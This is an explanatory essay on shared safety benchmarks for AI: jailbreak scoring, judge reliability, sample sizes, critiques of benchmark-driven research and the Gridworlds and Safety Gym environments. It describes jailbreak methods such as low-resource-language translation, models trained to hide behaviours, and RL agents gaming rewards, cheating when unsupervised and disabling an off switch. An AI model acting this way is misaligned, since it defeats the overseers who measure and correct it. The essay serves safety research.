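# Open-source safety benchmarks and the comparability and publication of AI safety research

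## What a shared safety benchmark is

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that researchers use to compare models or methods. In a safety benchmark, the tasks are situations in which an AI system might do something dangerous or abusive, and the score measures how often it does. One common design is to give a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) a list of harmful requests and count how many it helps with. A benchmark is open-source if anyone can download and run the tasks and scoring code.

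*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Developers cite benchmark scores in the documents they publish with new models, and auditors use the scores when advising on release. Frameworks such as the EU AI Act increasingly draw on them for risk assessment, according to *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). Safety researchers also use benchmarks to compare methods, because a common test should show whether a new method beats an old one.

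### The parts of a benchmark

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into a problem, a standard dataset, a metric and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, a test from 1998. The problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image. The usual version of the dataset has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The metric is the share of test images that the model identifies correctly.

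A leaderboard is a public ranking by score, and for several years Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's creators, kept one on a personal website. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) reprints the list as it stood in February 1999, with error rates ranging from 12.0% for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for the best neural network. Anyone with a new method could see the score to beat, which researchers call the baseline. Current methods have an error rate of about 0.13%, so close to the limit that MNIST no longer separates good models from better ones, a condition called saturation.

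A safety benchmark for language models has the same parts with some changes. The dataset is a prompt set, the requests that researchers put to the model, and there is often no training half because the model is already trained. The metric is more complicated because deciding whether a paragraph of text is dangerous is harder than checking a digit against a label. That decision is made by a judge, which can be a person, a simple program that searches for phrases, or another language model. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore treat a safety benchmark as two separable components, the prompt set and the scoring protocol, which is the judge together with its instructions, scale and threshold.

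Much of the literature concerns jailbreaks, inputs that people write to make a model give help that its developers trained it to refuse. The usual metric for a jailbreak is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = (requests for which the judge marks a response as harmful) ÷ (all requests in the prompt set)

The term "attack success rate" is slightly misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate counts the attacker's goals, not individual attacks. If an attacker tries one request fifty times and succeeds once, that request counts as a full success in many papers.

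### What openness adds

The earliest case, reconstructed by Hardt and Recht, shows the use of an open dataset most clearly. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky, at Bell Labs, scanned 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 writers onto punch cards. They tested a recognition method by Woody Bledsoe and reported that they could not reproduce his results. Bledsoe, surprised by the low numbers, asked for the data, and Highleyman mailed him the cards. Bledsoe trained on 40 of the writers, tested on the other 10, and got an error rate of about 60%. Chao Kong Chow, at another company, used the same cards and the same split and got 41.7%. A team at the Stanford Research Institute later reached 31.7%. The disagreement about Bledsoe's method had led to a series of results that outsiders could compare.

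Openness lets other people re-run, check and extend a test. *JailbreakBench* (2024), an open benchmark for attacks and defences, is designed for all three. It archives the jailbreak prompts, accepts new attacks and defences of any type under one set of metrics, and is light enough to run on rented cloud models.

A benchmark can be shared without being open. MLCommons, a consortium that maintains industry tests, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate with more than 24,000 prompts per language, divided between a public practice set and a private official one. It withholds the attack prompts and code for its newer jailbreak test, described in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), partly to prevent developers from tuning their models to the test and partly to avoid helping attackers. Auditors and trusted researchers can apply to see the evidence. Everyone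 else can use the results to compare models but cannot re-run the test. Open release also has a drawback, because public test items can end up in later models' training data.

### The Common Task Framework

According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), benchmarks began as a way for buyers to choose between computers by running the same program on each. Machine learning adopted benchmarks in earnest in the 1980s through speech recognition, a field that then had little funding or respect.

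In 1966 a report from a committee led by John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. In a 1969 letter, Pierce compared speech researchers to "mad inventors" who built elaborate systems and learned nothing certain from them. *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's 2010 obituary of the IBM speech researcher, describes how the field recovered. From 1972 Jelinek's group compared algorithms on stable training and test sets with an automatic metric. Charles Wayne, who started a speech programme in 1986 at DARPA, the US military's research funder, extended the comparison to whole research groups, all using the same data and metric. The US standards institute NIST curated the material, including TIMIT, a corpus of 6,300 utterances from 630 speakers that first appeared on CD-ROM in December 1988.

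At first many researchers complained that the constant testing was like going back to kindergarten. But the method, now known as the Common Task Framework, made the field easier to enter and produced evidence of gradual progress that could justify decades of stable funding. DARPA applied it to translation, text retrieval and other problems, and researchers began to use it even where no funder required it. In 1987 David Aha, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of datasets online. Machine learning researchers quickly adopted the collection, in part because it let them compare their results with earlier ones on the same tasks.

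### Two numbers that cannot be compared

Without a common task, results from different groups can be hard to compare. Suppose two groups each publish a new jailbreak and test it on the same model, with one try per request. Group A writes 100 harmful requests and counts a success whenever the response lacks a phrase like "I cannot help with that". Its attack scores 80%. Group B writes a different list, leaves out any request the model would answer without an attack, and counts a success only when a judge finds specific, usable instructions in the response. Its attack scores 40%.

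A's method looks twice as strong, but the gap could come from how the two groups chose their prompts and judged the answers. Suppose 50 of A's 80 successes are rambling answers that contain neither a refusal nor any help, which leaves 30. Suppose also that 10 of those 30 answer mild requests that the model would have helped with anyway. If those 10 requests are removed from the list, as B would have done, A's attack has succeeded on 20 requests out of 90, or 22%. Each group's number is correct by its own definition of success and for its own prompts. If both groups had used the same prompts and the same judge, the remaining difference would have come from the attacks themselves, apart from chance and the judge's mistakes.

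Published figures are often more extreme than those in this example. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three models with 50 requests. One of the attacks translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It scored 96.0% when the judge searched for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when the judge was a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answer was, and it fell from first place to last among the eight attacks. When the researchers read one model's final responses, they found that 31 of the 50 merely translated the request back into English. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports that researchers commonly validate a judge on their own data against their own baselines. This makes even the evidence that a judge works hard to apply from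 one paper to another.

An attack's score depends as much on the number of tries as on the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring attack generated 392 responses per request and submitted the most promising one, while the other generated only one. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The extra tries alone could therefore account for much of the gap.

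Chouldechova and colleagues also show that using the same judge for every system can still produce misleading comparisons. Suppose two systems each give harmful responses half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses. On the first system, the judge catches 90% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, for a score of 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, for a score of 46%. The second system looks safer, even though both give harmful responses equally often. Fixing the prompts, the judge and the number of tries removes differences caused by researchers' choices, but the scores will still be misleading if the judge errs more on one system's style of answer.

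### Models, methods and inspection tools

Benchmarks in this field compare three sorts of thing, and success with one sort says little about the others.

Some safety benchmarks compare models. Maple and colleagues put 264 requests to eight models, first plainly and then as jailbreaks, and had the same judges grade both sets of responses under the same rules. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% on average with the jailbreaks. A test like this helps someone choose between products, but it is much less useful for explaining why one did better, because the models differ in size, training data and much else.

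Other benchmarks hold the model fixed and compare safety methods, or the attacks those methods must withstand. *JailbreakBench* tracks the leading attacks and defences so that later papers can start from open baselines. This use matters most for the claim that benchmarks help research, since a researcher with a new defence needs to know how the previous defence did on the same model.

A newer group compares the tools researchers use to inspect models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a particular country, and to avoid admitting it. An investigating program then questions each model with the help of one tool and makes ten guesses. It named the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which gives the model many varied fragments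 of text to continue, raised this to 58.0%, while one of the worst, which shifts the model's internal activity towards honesty, lowered it to 22.3%. The team released the models, the training data and the code. Because the researchers planted the behaviours, *AuditBench* has a known right answer, which most safety tests lack, but tools that find planted behaviours may not find ones that arose by accident.

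### Scores and rankings

"Comparable" can mean that models' scores carry over from one test to another, or only that their ranking does. In image recognition, rankings have carried over well, but accuracy scores shift even between similar datasets. Hardt reports in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that models rank largely the same on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset that resembles ImageNet in little except size, trained the main model designs on it from scratch, and found the same ranking. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main contribution of benchmarks to science.

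This is less reassuring for language models. Each is trained on a different and mostly unknown part of the internet, so a worse model may have been trained on more material that resembles the test. Many benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models to such a ranking can change the order at the top.

Two safety benchmarks can rank the same models differently even when they cover the same subject. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children, ran five of the models it tested on an older child-safety benchmark and got a substantially different ranking. GPT-5.4 did well on the older test, where it firmly refused direct harmful requests, but often failed on *CAREBench*, which tests whether a model notices early signs of danger to a child. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 swapped places in the ranking. Both rankings may be sound, since the benchmarks measure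 different abilities that are both called child safety.

### Why "unsafe" is harder to score than "wrong"

A capability test usually has an answer key. Khan and Hadfield-Menell write that harm often has no objective label to check against, so the judge has to infer it from signs such as actionable detail. Five benchmarks in their study took their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI companies but set different thresholds for counting a response as harmful. HarmEval's judge flags a response that raises an ethical concern, JailbreakBench's judge requires specific harmful details, and ForbiddenQuestions counts almost any answer.

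Yu and colleagues trace the difficulty to the kind of judgement involved. GPT-5 is a better model than GPT-2 by any ordinary measure, but it may score worse on a test of potential harm because it can help with weapon design and GPT-2 cannot. Which model is "better" then depends on how people use it and what they consider acceptable. One developer of a mental-health benchmark told Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in an interview for *Between Rigor and Reality*, that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm in their field.

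The prompts need the same scrutiny as the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published list of harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Answering it doesn't break the companies' rules under any reasonable reading, yet the benchmark counts the answer against the model.

### Three claims

Advocates of shared safety benchmarks say that a common test makes results from different papers comparable. Researchers can partly check this claim by re-running old methods under one set of conditions, or by swapping prompts and judges to see how the results change.

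They also say that research goes faster when everyone has the same baseline to beat. Speech recognition is the main precedent, but a speech recogniser's transcript can be checked against the words someone spoke. It is an open question how far this precedent applies when people dispute the right answer.

The remaining claim is that benchmarks make safety work easier to publish. Freiesleben and Zezulka write that machine learning researchers justify a new algorithm mainly by beating the best earlier score. This suggests that work in a field without accepted scores is harder to get past reviewers. Critics of benchmarks have complained about the same effect. Hardt and Recht recount that at a 1995 conference, Lorenza Saitta objected that Aha's collection of datasets let researchers publish dull papers about tiny improvements.

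None of the three claims implies that a model with a better score is safer. Maple and colleagues note that a system which does nothing is "vacuously safe". For example, a model that refused every request would be useless but would get a perfect score on a benchmark that counted only harmful answers.

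## Theoretical arguments for and against a common baseline

Speech recognition did well after researchers agreed on a common test, but one success does not explain why a common test would speed up research, or show whether it would do so for safety. Advocates have proposed several mechanisms. Most critics accept that these mechanisms work but worry that they may push a field in the wrong direction.

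### Building on other people's work

In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho credits the speed of recent progress in machine learning to three practices that matured together. Researchers share data, share code that others can re-run exactly, and compete on shared benchmarks, which Donoho calls challenges. When the data, code and benchmarks are all freely available online, reproducing a result takes almost no human effort, a condition Donoho calls "frictionless reproducibility". Someone who hears of a new result can start running the original experiment, or a modified version, within minutes.

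Under the older standard, authors released some code and data and described the remaining steps in the paper. Anyone who tried to repeat the work had to guess at the undocumented steps. If the attempt failed, they could not tell whether the original result or their guess was wrong. Experienced researchers learned to distrust results from other groups.

Donoho argues that shared data, shared code and a common challenge are all necessary, and he considers cases where one is missing. Without a challenge, people explore a dataset and report what they see, but they have no defined task to improve on. The Netflix contest had data and a leaderboard, but entrants shared little code and so could not build on one another's methods. In much clinical research, researchers can publish the task and the algorithm, but the patient data stay private.

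The challenge is the least obvious of the three. It reduces a contribution to one number that others can reproduce. Donoho thinks this motivates them to do so, with each new top score leading other researchers to copy and modify the winning method. In a safety field that worked this way, a researcher could download the leading defence against jailbreaks, re-run the published attacks on it, change one component and find out the same day whether the change had helped.

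The evidence for this is historical. Contests improved the recognition of faces, fingerprints and speech well before deep learning, with quite different techniques, so the gains are unlikely to have come from one lucky algorithm. But computing power also grew enormously over those decades. Donoho also concedes that the leading AI companies, apart from Meta, often share neither data nor models. It is hard to credit their progress to sharing when they often don't share, though they did start from methods that the open community had developed.

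One of Donoho's own examples shows that a tool can become standard for reasons other than accuracy. A biologist working with Donoho at first wondered whether to trust Seurat, a software package for analysing gene activity in single cells. A few meetings later, the biologist reported that nobody would take results seriously unless they were presented in Seurat. Donoho looked at the competing packages and concluded that Seurat had spread because it was the easiest to re-run and made attractive plots.

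### Turning a worry into a problem

The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, a guide that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside began drafting in 2022, argues for a common baseline in safety research in particular. Its premise is that metrics drive machine learning, so people who want to popularise a new subfield have to define its metrics.

Researchers can do little with a worry as broad as "an AI system might deceive its users". A benchmark designer tries to find a smaller problem that resembles the large one and is simple enough to improve on. Once the smaller problem has a score, researchers can directly compare quite different approaches and detect small improvements, which matter because machine learning often advances by accumulating them.

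Hendrycks and Woodside also argue that building a benchmark is a safer use of research effort than developing a method, because new techniques regularly replace old ones. Language researchers now use almost nothing from before BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, and a safety technique from the late 2000s would probably be obsolete too. A good dataset from that time might still be in use, and the researchers who had gathered around it would still be working on safety. Datasets also become outdated, as MNIST did, so benchmarks are only relatively safer.

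The guide's design rules rest on the view that a benchmark's qualities multiply, so one serious fault, such as awkward software, can leave an otherwise excellent test unused. The guide recommends one headline number, because people won't remember eight. Designers should state a clear floor and ceiling, and the best current score should be low, since researchers who see 90% assume little remains to be done. The first paper should include a simple baseline and a modified method that beats it, to show that progress is possible. The test should never need updating, so that scores stay comparable over the years.

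The guide advises against human judgement in scoring, partly because it is expensive and partly because needing it suggests that nobody has worked out what good performance is. This rule suits safety benchmarks poorly because often nobody has worked that out, as with the psychiatrists who could not agree on what counted as harm. An automatic judge makes scoring cheaper but does not settle the disagreement.

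In *Race to the Top*, Duan (2022) argues that most researchers work on established problems because they can earn prestige by doing so. A respected safety benchmark would let them earn prestige by making systems safer, even if they had never worried about safety. Duan is thinking especially of Chinese researchers, because competition over benchmarks crosses borders easily and an academic contest looks less political than a Western proposal for regulation. Companies might also compete if the public came to see a good safety score as impressive.

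Duan expects the same incentives to produce too few good benchmarks. Designing one is risky for a junior researcher because only a few become popular, and a company has little reason to build a test that makes its own models look bad. Duan also concedes that a benchmark will not persuade anyone that a problem matters. It helps most when a group of researchers already cares about the problem but has only anecdotal evidence.

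### What a reviewer can check

The claim about publication rests on how reviewers spend their time. Suppose a paper's authors test a new defence on their own prompts, with their own judge, against an older defence they re-implemented. The reviewer has to ask whether the prompts were too easy, whether the judge was too lenient and whether the authors made a fair effort with the older defence. Any of these doubts can get the paper rejected, and settling them would take days.

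If a paper tests a new defence on an open benchmark, the reviewer can look up the best published score under the same rules and see whether the defence beats it. If the number looks suspicious, the reviewer can run the code. Donoho describes the resulting style of paper, which documents what a procedure does, on which public dataset, by which metric and with which public code. Such papers are quicker to write and evaluate. Beating the best earlier score matters so much that Freiesleben and Zezulka, borrowing a phrase from Moritz Hardt, call it the "iron rule" of machine learning.

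A benchmark score that anyone can check is valuable because peer review is otherwise erratic. In 2014, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. One committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with the 77.5% expected if decisions had been random.

The position paper *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh et al., 2026) describes the same mechanism as a fault. It argues that reviewers short of time give too much weight to benchmark scores because they are easy to check. When many reviewers take this shortcut, their errors no longer cancel out. The paper's example is the 2014 article that introduced generative adversarial networks, a method of generating images. The article did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer thought it perhaps not "quite strong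 enough" for the conference. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. The case shows both the pressure to favor benchmark results and that reviewers can resist it.

A common baseline should make it easier to publish work that produces a better score, but it may make it harder to publish work that identifies a new threat, introduces a new concept or criticizes the test, because such work doesn't produce a score to compare.

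### Why rankings can survive when scores do not

All of these arguments assume that a better result on the benchmark indicates improvement outside it. The best evidence on this assumption comes from image recognition, where researchers have rebuilt tests and compared results on the old and new versions.

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new test set for ImageNet, the standard image benchmark of the 2010s, and ran existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, but the ranking hardly changed. In one version of the experiment, a model got credit if the right label was among its five best guesses. In that version, the twelve leading models each lost at most one percentage point, and the only ones to swap places were neighbours whose original scores had differed by 0.1 points or less.

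*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) replaced the training data as well. None of its 1,000 classes appears in ImageNet, and no human checked the labels. The researchers gave each of six designs, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), the same tuning budget. The best reached about 50% accuracy, compared with about 85% on ImageNet. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and the relative improvements between them were roughly the same.

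A thought experiment in the same paper helps explain how this can happen. If 40% of a benchmark's labels are replaced with random ones, a model that scored 80% on the original will score about 48%, and one that scored 70% will score about 42%. Both new scores greatly understate the models' ability, but the better model still ranks first. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's group has proved that it is best to collect just one label per item when labellers are unreliable.

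This result is somewhat reassuring for safety researchers, whose judges make many mistakes. But it depends on a judge making mistakes equally often on every system. If the judge errs more on one system, collecting more responses won't correct for that.

Rankings of language models are less stable, partly because each model has seen different training data. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific examples before testing. This suits capability tests better than safety tests, because training a model on examples of safe responses changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Comparisons of defences on one fixed model largely avoid the problem of differing training data, since every defence is applied to the same model.

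Rankings that combine many tasks have a different weakness. Hardt compares them to elections in which the tasks are the voters, and elections have well-known paradoxes. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks and orders models by their average place. Model A comes first on two tasks and second on the third, for an average of 1.33. Model B comes second on the first two and first on the third, for an average of 1.67, so A leads. Now add two weak models that trail both A and B on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's places become first, first and fourth, an average of 2, while B's stay the same. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that rankings are more sensitive to such irrelevant changes when the tasks are more diverse.

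Hardt also expects problems with using models to judge other models. Researchers increasingly do this as models overtake the people who grade them, but the judges are biased in their own favour. Statisticians can correct the bias with a small number of reliable human labels. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction is worth no more than doubling the number of human labels, so a team with 200 expert labels would get at most the precision of 400.

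### How many prompts a comparison needs

Whether 400 is enough depends on the size of the difference that researchers want to detect. Suppose that two defences let through harmful responses at rates near *p*, and that a team tests each on its own random sample of *n* prompts. Each measured rate has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The variance of the difference between two independent rates is the sum of their variances, 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. By the usual convention, a difference *d* counts as real when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which chance alone would produce only about 5% of the time. Solving for *n* gives:

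n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96/d)²

At a rate of 20%, 2*p*(1 − *p*) is 0.32. With 100 prompts per defence, the smallest difference that passes the threshold is about 11 percentage points. For a one-point difference to pass, a team would need about 12,300 prompts per defence. Even then, if the true difference is exactly one point, the measured difference will fall short of the threshold about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the team would need about 25,000 prompts per defence.

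Many safety comparisons use far fewer prompts. Nguyen and colleagues' study of jailbreaks used 50 requests, which is enough to distinguish between two rates near 20% only if they differ by at least about 16 points. That sample was large enough to detect the very large differences between judges in that study, but a three-point improvement on 50 prompts provides very little evidence of a real difference.

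Testing both defences on the same prompts greatly reduces the number of prompts needed to detect a difference between them. Some prompts are harder to defend against than others, and with separate samples one defence may get more of the hard ones by chance. With shared prompts, both defences face the same difficulty, and the measured difference depends only on the prompts where one succeeds and the other fails.

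Suppose two defences are tested on the same 2,000 prompts. Defence A fails on 400 (20%) and defence B on 380 (19%). Both fail on 340, so A alone fails on 60 and B alone on 40. If the defences were equally good, each of these 100 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way. A split of 60 to 40 is two standard deviations from even, just enough to be statistically significant. If each defence were tested on a separate sample of 2,000 prompts, the same one-point gap would be only 0.8 standard errors and would count as noise. The paired comparison is known as McNemar's test, and Stata's *Approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using h2oml* (2025) explains the procedure. Williams (2026) reviews how researchers compare models and also stresses paired comparisons, but recommends Bayesian methods over significance tests such as McNemar's.

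When the difference d between two defences is small, the number of prompts needed to detect it is roughly (1.96/d)² times the share of prompts on which they disagree. Detecting a one-point difference takes about 1,900 prompts if they disagree on 5% of them, and about 3,800 if they disagree on 10%. The Center for AI Safety's guide recommends that designers make a 1% improvement reliably detectable and reports, from experience, that this takes at least a few thousand test items. That would be too few for separate samples at a rate of 20%, but it is about right for shared prompts if the methods are fairly similar. A shared prompt set therefore provides more information per prompt, which is a practical argument for common baselines that doesn't depend on a theory about research communities.

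Small test samples can also make leaderboards misleading. Suppose twenty teams submit defences that all have a true failure rate of 20%, and each is tested on 100 prompts. If luck affects each team independently, the lowest measured failure rate will typically be about 12.5%. The winner will appear to have cut failures by more than a third, even though its defence is no better than the others. Donoho acknowledges that random tweaks can win a close contest through noise, and relies on other researchers to detect this by inspecting the winning code.

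### Goodhart's law

In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

A researcher using a safety benchmark tries many versions of a defence and keeps whichever scores best. Some versions raise the score by making the model safer, and others by exploiting the test, for instance by training the model to open with an apology when the judge searches for apologies. The researcher may not notice the difference, and selecting on the score alone favours both equally. As real improvements become harder to find, exploits make up a growing share of the gains.

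Hardt accepts this criticism and most of the other standard ones, but notes that ImageNet still guided model builders reliably for nearly a decade. Statisticians had recommended keeping test sets locked away, yet machine learning researchers put theirs online, where popular ones were downloaded millions of times. If models had earned their rankings by exploiting the original test set, the new one that Recht and colleagues built would have revealed it, but the order stayed almost the same. This suggests that competition distorted the scores much more than the rankings.

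Hendrycks and Woodside suggest making benchmarks harder to game from the start. They advise designers to include many sources of variety, such as different writers and different kinds of attack, and say ImageNet was harder to game because it had unusually many categories. Peer reviewers are a further safeguard, though Hendrycks and Woodside admit that reviewers sometimes fail to notice gaming.

Another suggestion is to keep adding new test items that the latest models get wrong. This conflicts with the guide's advice to keep a benchmark fixed, and Hardt's group has proved that progress on such dynamic benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

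ImageNet's record may be a poor guide to safety tests. An image classifier has few ways to score well other than naming the objects in the pictures. A defence has easier ways, most obviously refusing every request, so a safety benchmark needs to penalise them explicitly. ImageNet's record is more relevant to benchmarks that do this, for example by also scoring whether the model answers harmless requests.

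### One rule for a whole field

Some critics would object even to a benchmark that nobody could game. Bernard Koch and David Peterson (2024) call benchmarking an "epistemic monoculture". In the position paper *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) summarises their objection, which is that benchmarking privileges certain tasks and marginalises other goals.

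Lotfi and colleagues develop the point with the biological term exaptation, the reuse of a trait for something other than its original function, as when bones from the jaws of early mammals became part of the middle ear. Research has similar cases, such as graphics processors, which engineers built to draw images quickly and which later made deep learning practical. An idea can be reused this way only if somebody keeps working on it in the meantime, and in a field that rewards scores, people drop ideas that score badly. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, for example, many researchers left neural networks for support vector machines, a rival technique that did better on the benchmarks of the time.

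New methods are also at a disadvantage because the leading method has years of tuning and software behind it, which a new one has to match before it looks competitive. Neural translation systems existed by 1997, but statistical systems dominated until faster hardware and better training methods let neural systems quickly overtake them. In a commentary on Donoho that Lotfi and colleagues quote, Recht compares machine learning to a huge genetic algorithm that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible" and ignores other goals.

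Defenders of benchmarks can reply that each of these ideas eventually succeeded, often on a benchmark. The critics answer that nobody can list the ideas that were abandoned, and compare themselves to conservationists, who protect species without knowing which will turn out to matter. That is a fair reason to protect some unfashionable work, but not a way to decide how much. Lotfi and colleagues ask for additional venues, long-term funding and reviewers who reward novelty separately from performance, all of which are compatible with benchmarks.

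Monoculture also seems a remote danger for safety research at present. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, and groups still report results that nobody can compare. The field could agree on several baselines and remain quite diverse.

Diaz-Rodriguez's own objection is that a score shows that a method works but not why. If a team changes the model, the data and the training procedure together, some changes may raise the score while others lower it, and the final score won't show which ones helped. Diaz-Rodriguez would instead judge research by its ideas. Under this approach, an author explains how some mechanism works, works out what pattern should appear if the explanation is right, and designs an experiment to look for it.

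The paper illustrates this with an imaginary study. A simplified analysis suggests that language models stick more closely to a topic as the prompt gets longer, so the similarity between prompt and response should rise with prompt length. The experimenter draws prompts of 10 to 200 tokens (short pieces of text) from 200 private documents and includes an older kind of network without the relevant mechanism as a control. A flat trend would refute the idea. The study is cheap enough for a small university group, but Diaz-Rodriguez expects reviewers today would ask for newer models and a leaderboard result.

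Diaz-Rodriguez reports the counterargument that researchers can tune a tailor-made experiment to confirm the explanation they favour, often without realising it, while a benchmark built by someone else is harder to tune this way. Controls and predictions stated in advance reduce that risk. Benchmarks and tailor-made experiments also serve different purposes. Someone choosing a defence for a product needs to know which one stops more attacks, and an explanation of how each works will not answer that. The explanation may be more useful for judging whether a defence will hold against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

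### Fixing the wrong measure

The objection most specific to safety is that the field may agree on a metric before it agrees on what to measure. Lotfi and colleagues argue that people have to work out through debate what counts as safe or aligned with human values, whereas the rules of Go are fixed before the game starts and whether a photograph contains a bird does not depend on who is asking. Decades of experience in capability research have shown that better scores roughly track real progress. Nobody has yet shown this for alignment, so a benchmark may speed up progress only towards "whichever operationalization happens to gain traction first".

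Early choices of benchmark are hard to undo. Hendrycks and Woodside note that the most used benchmarks attract the most new users, simply because researchers want to compare their results with existing ones. Lotfi and colleagues add that regulators are starting to write benchmarks into rules, which are much harder to revise than academic habits.

Duan considers this danger and still prefers a flawed benchmark to none. Researchers can find specific faults in a published test more easily than in a vague list of "best practices", and arguing over the test brings their disagreements into the open. Even a misdirected competition would bring money and skilled people into safety work. Writing a test can also sharpen the concept it measures. For example, a designer who wants to measure honesty in a language model must first decide what it would mean for the model to believe something.

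Duan also thinks that a bad benchmark is unlikely to have much influence, because a benchmark has to get so many things right before anyone uses it. This part of the reply is weak, because the qualities that attract users are low cost, good software, a simple score and a well-connected author, and a test can have all of them while measuring the wrong thing. Seurat's success shows how much ease of use can help a tool spread. As an example of what could go wrong, Duan describes a crude honesty test that penalises only obvious lies. Developers who used it to select models would favour models that lie skilfully as well as honest ones.

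## A case history: test environments for safe reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence so far comes from speech and image recognition, but AI safety also has an example. Starting in 2017, researchers built a series of shared tests for reinforcement learning, and others were still using them in late 2026. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error in an environment, usually a game or a simulation. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, and training gradually shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring more reward.

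### A score the agent never sees

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) observed that the right dataset, such as MNIST or ImageNet, had often sped up progress in machine learning, and that safety research had no comprehensive equivalent. The team, mostly at DeepMind, released open-source environments covering eight safety problems, such as whether an agent interferes with its own off switch. Each environment is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells.

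Each environment has a reward, which the agent receives, and a performance function, which is hidden from the agent and measures how well it does what the researchers want. In four of the eight problems the two scores are identical, and the challenge is to earn reward when, for example, the surroundings change. In the other four they differ, because designers often leave something they care about out of the reward.

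One of these environments is a boat race. The designers want the boat to circle a track clockwise, so they give it 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. But the boat can also get 3 points every second step by moving off an arrow tile and back on again. Over an episode of 100 steps, this earns as much as circling the track. The performance function measures net progress around the track, so a boat that does this scores about zero.

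Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each environment. Both learned to shuttle back and forth in the boat race. In another environment, both took a forbidden shortcut only in episodes with no supervisor to punish it. In a third, where the reward depended on how many tomato plants looked watered, both went to a cell that made every plant look watered. As theory had predicted, A2C learned to disable its off switch and Rainbow did not. Both failed to cross a bridge over lava after the researchers moved the bridge by one cell.

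The researchers had expected the failures on the hidden scores, since neither algorithm had any mechanism for dealing with them. They also saw that the suite would make a poor contest, because someone could get excellent scores by training an agent on the hidden performance function without making any progress, as each function fits only its own small grid. They wanted methods that would generalise, and warned that although a test suite can reveal a problem, it cannot prove that there isn't one. They suggested three-dimensional worlds with realistic physics as a next step.

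### Safety Gym and the cost limit

OpenAI released a suite of that kind, Safety Gym, in November 2019. It focuses on safe exploration, the problem of keeping an agent from behaving dangerously while it is still learning. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei complained that papers on this problem used different environments and evaluation procedures, which made it hard to compare methods or see which were promising. Researchers also had not agreed on what to measure. Some looked at graphs of unsafe behaviour during training and preferred the method with fewer spikes, while others counted how often an agent entered an unsafe state.

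Ray and colleagues proposed that everyone adopt constrained reinforcement learning, an existing approach that separates the task from the safety requirement. The release post, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), explains it with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer fixes the fine in advance, and if trips pay well enough, reckless driving is worth the fines. In the constrained version the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets it. Formally, the agent should

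maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

where r is the reward at each step, c is the cost, T is the length of an episode and E means the average over many episodes. The cost is 1 if the agent does something unsafe at that step and 0 if it does not. In the experiments an episode lasted 1,000 steps and the limit d was 25, so an agent could behave unsafely for 2.5% of the time on average.

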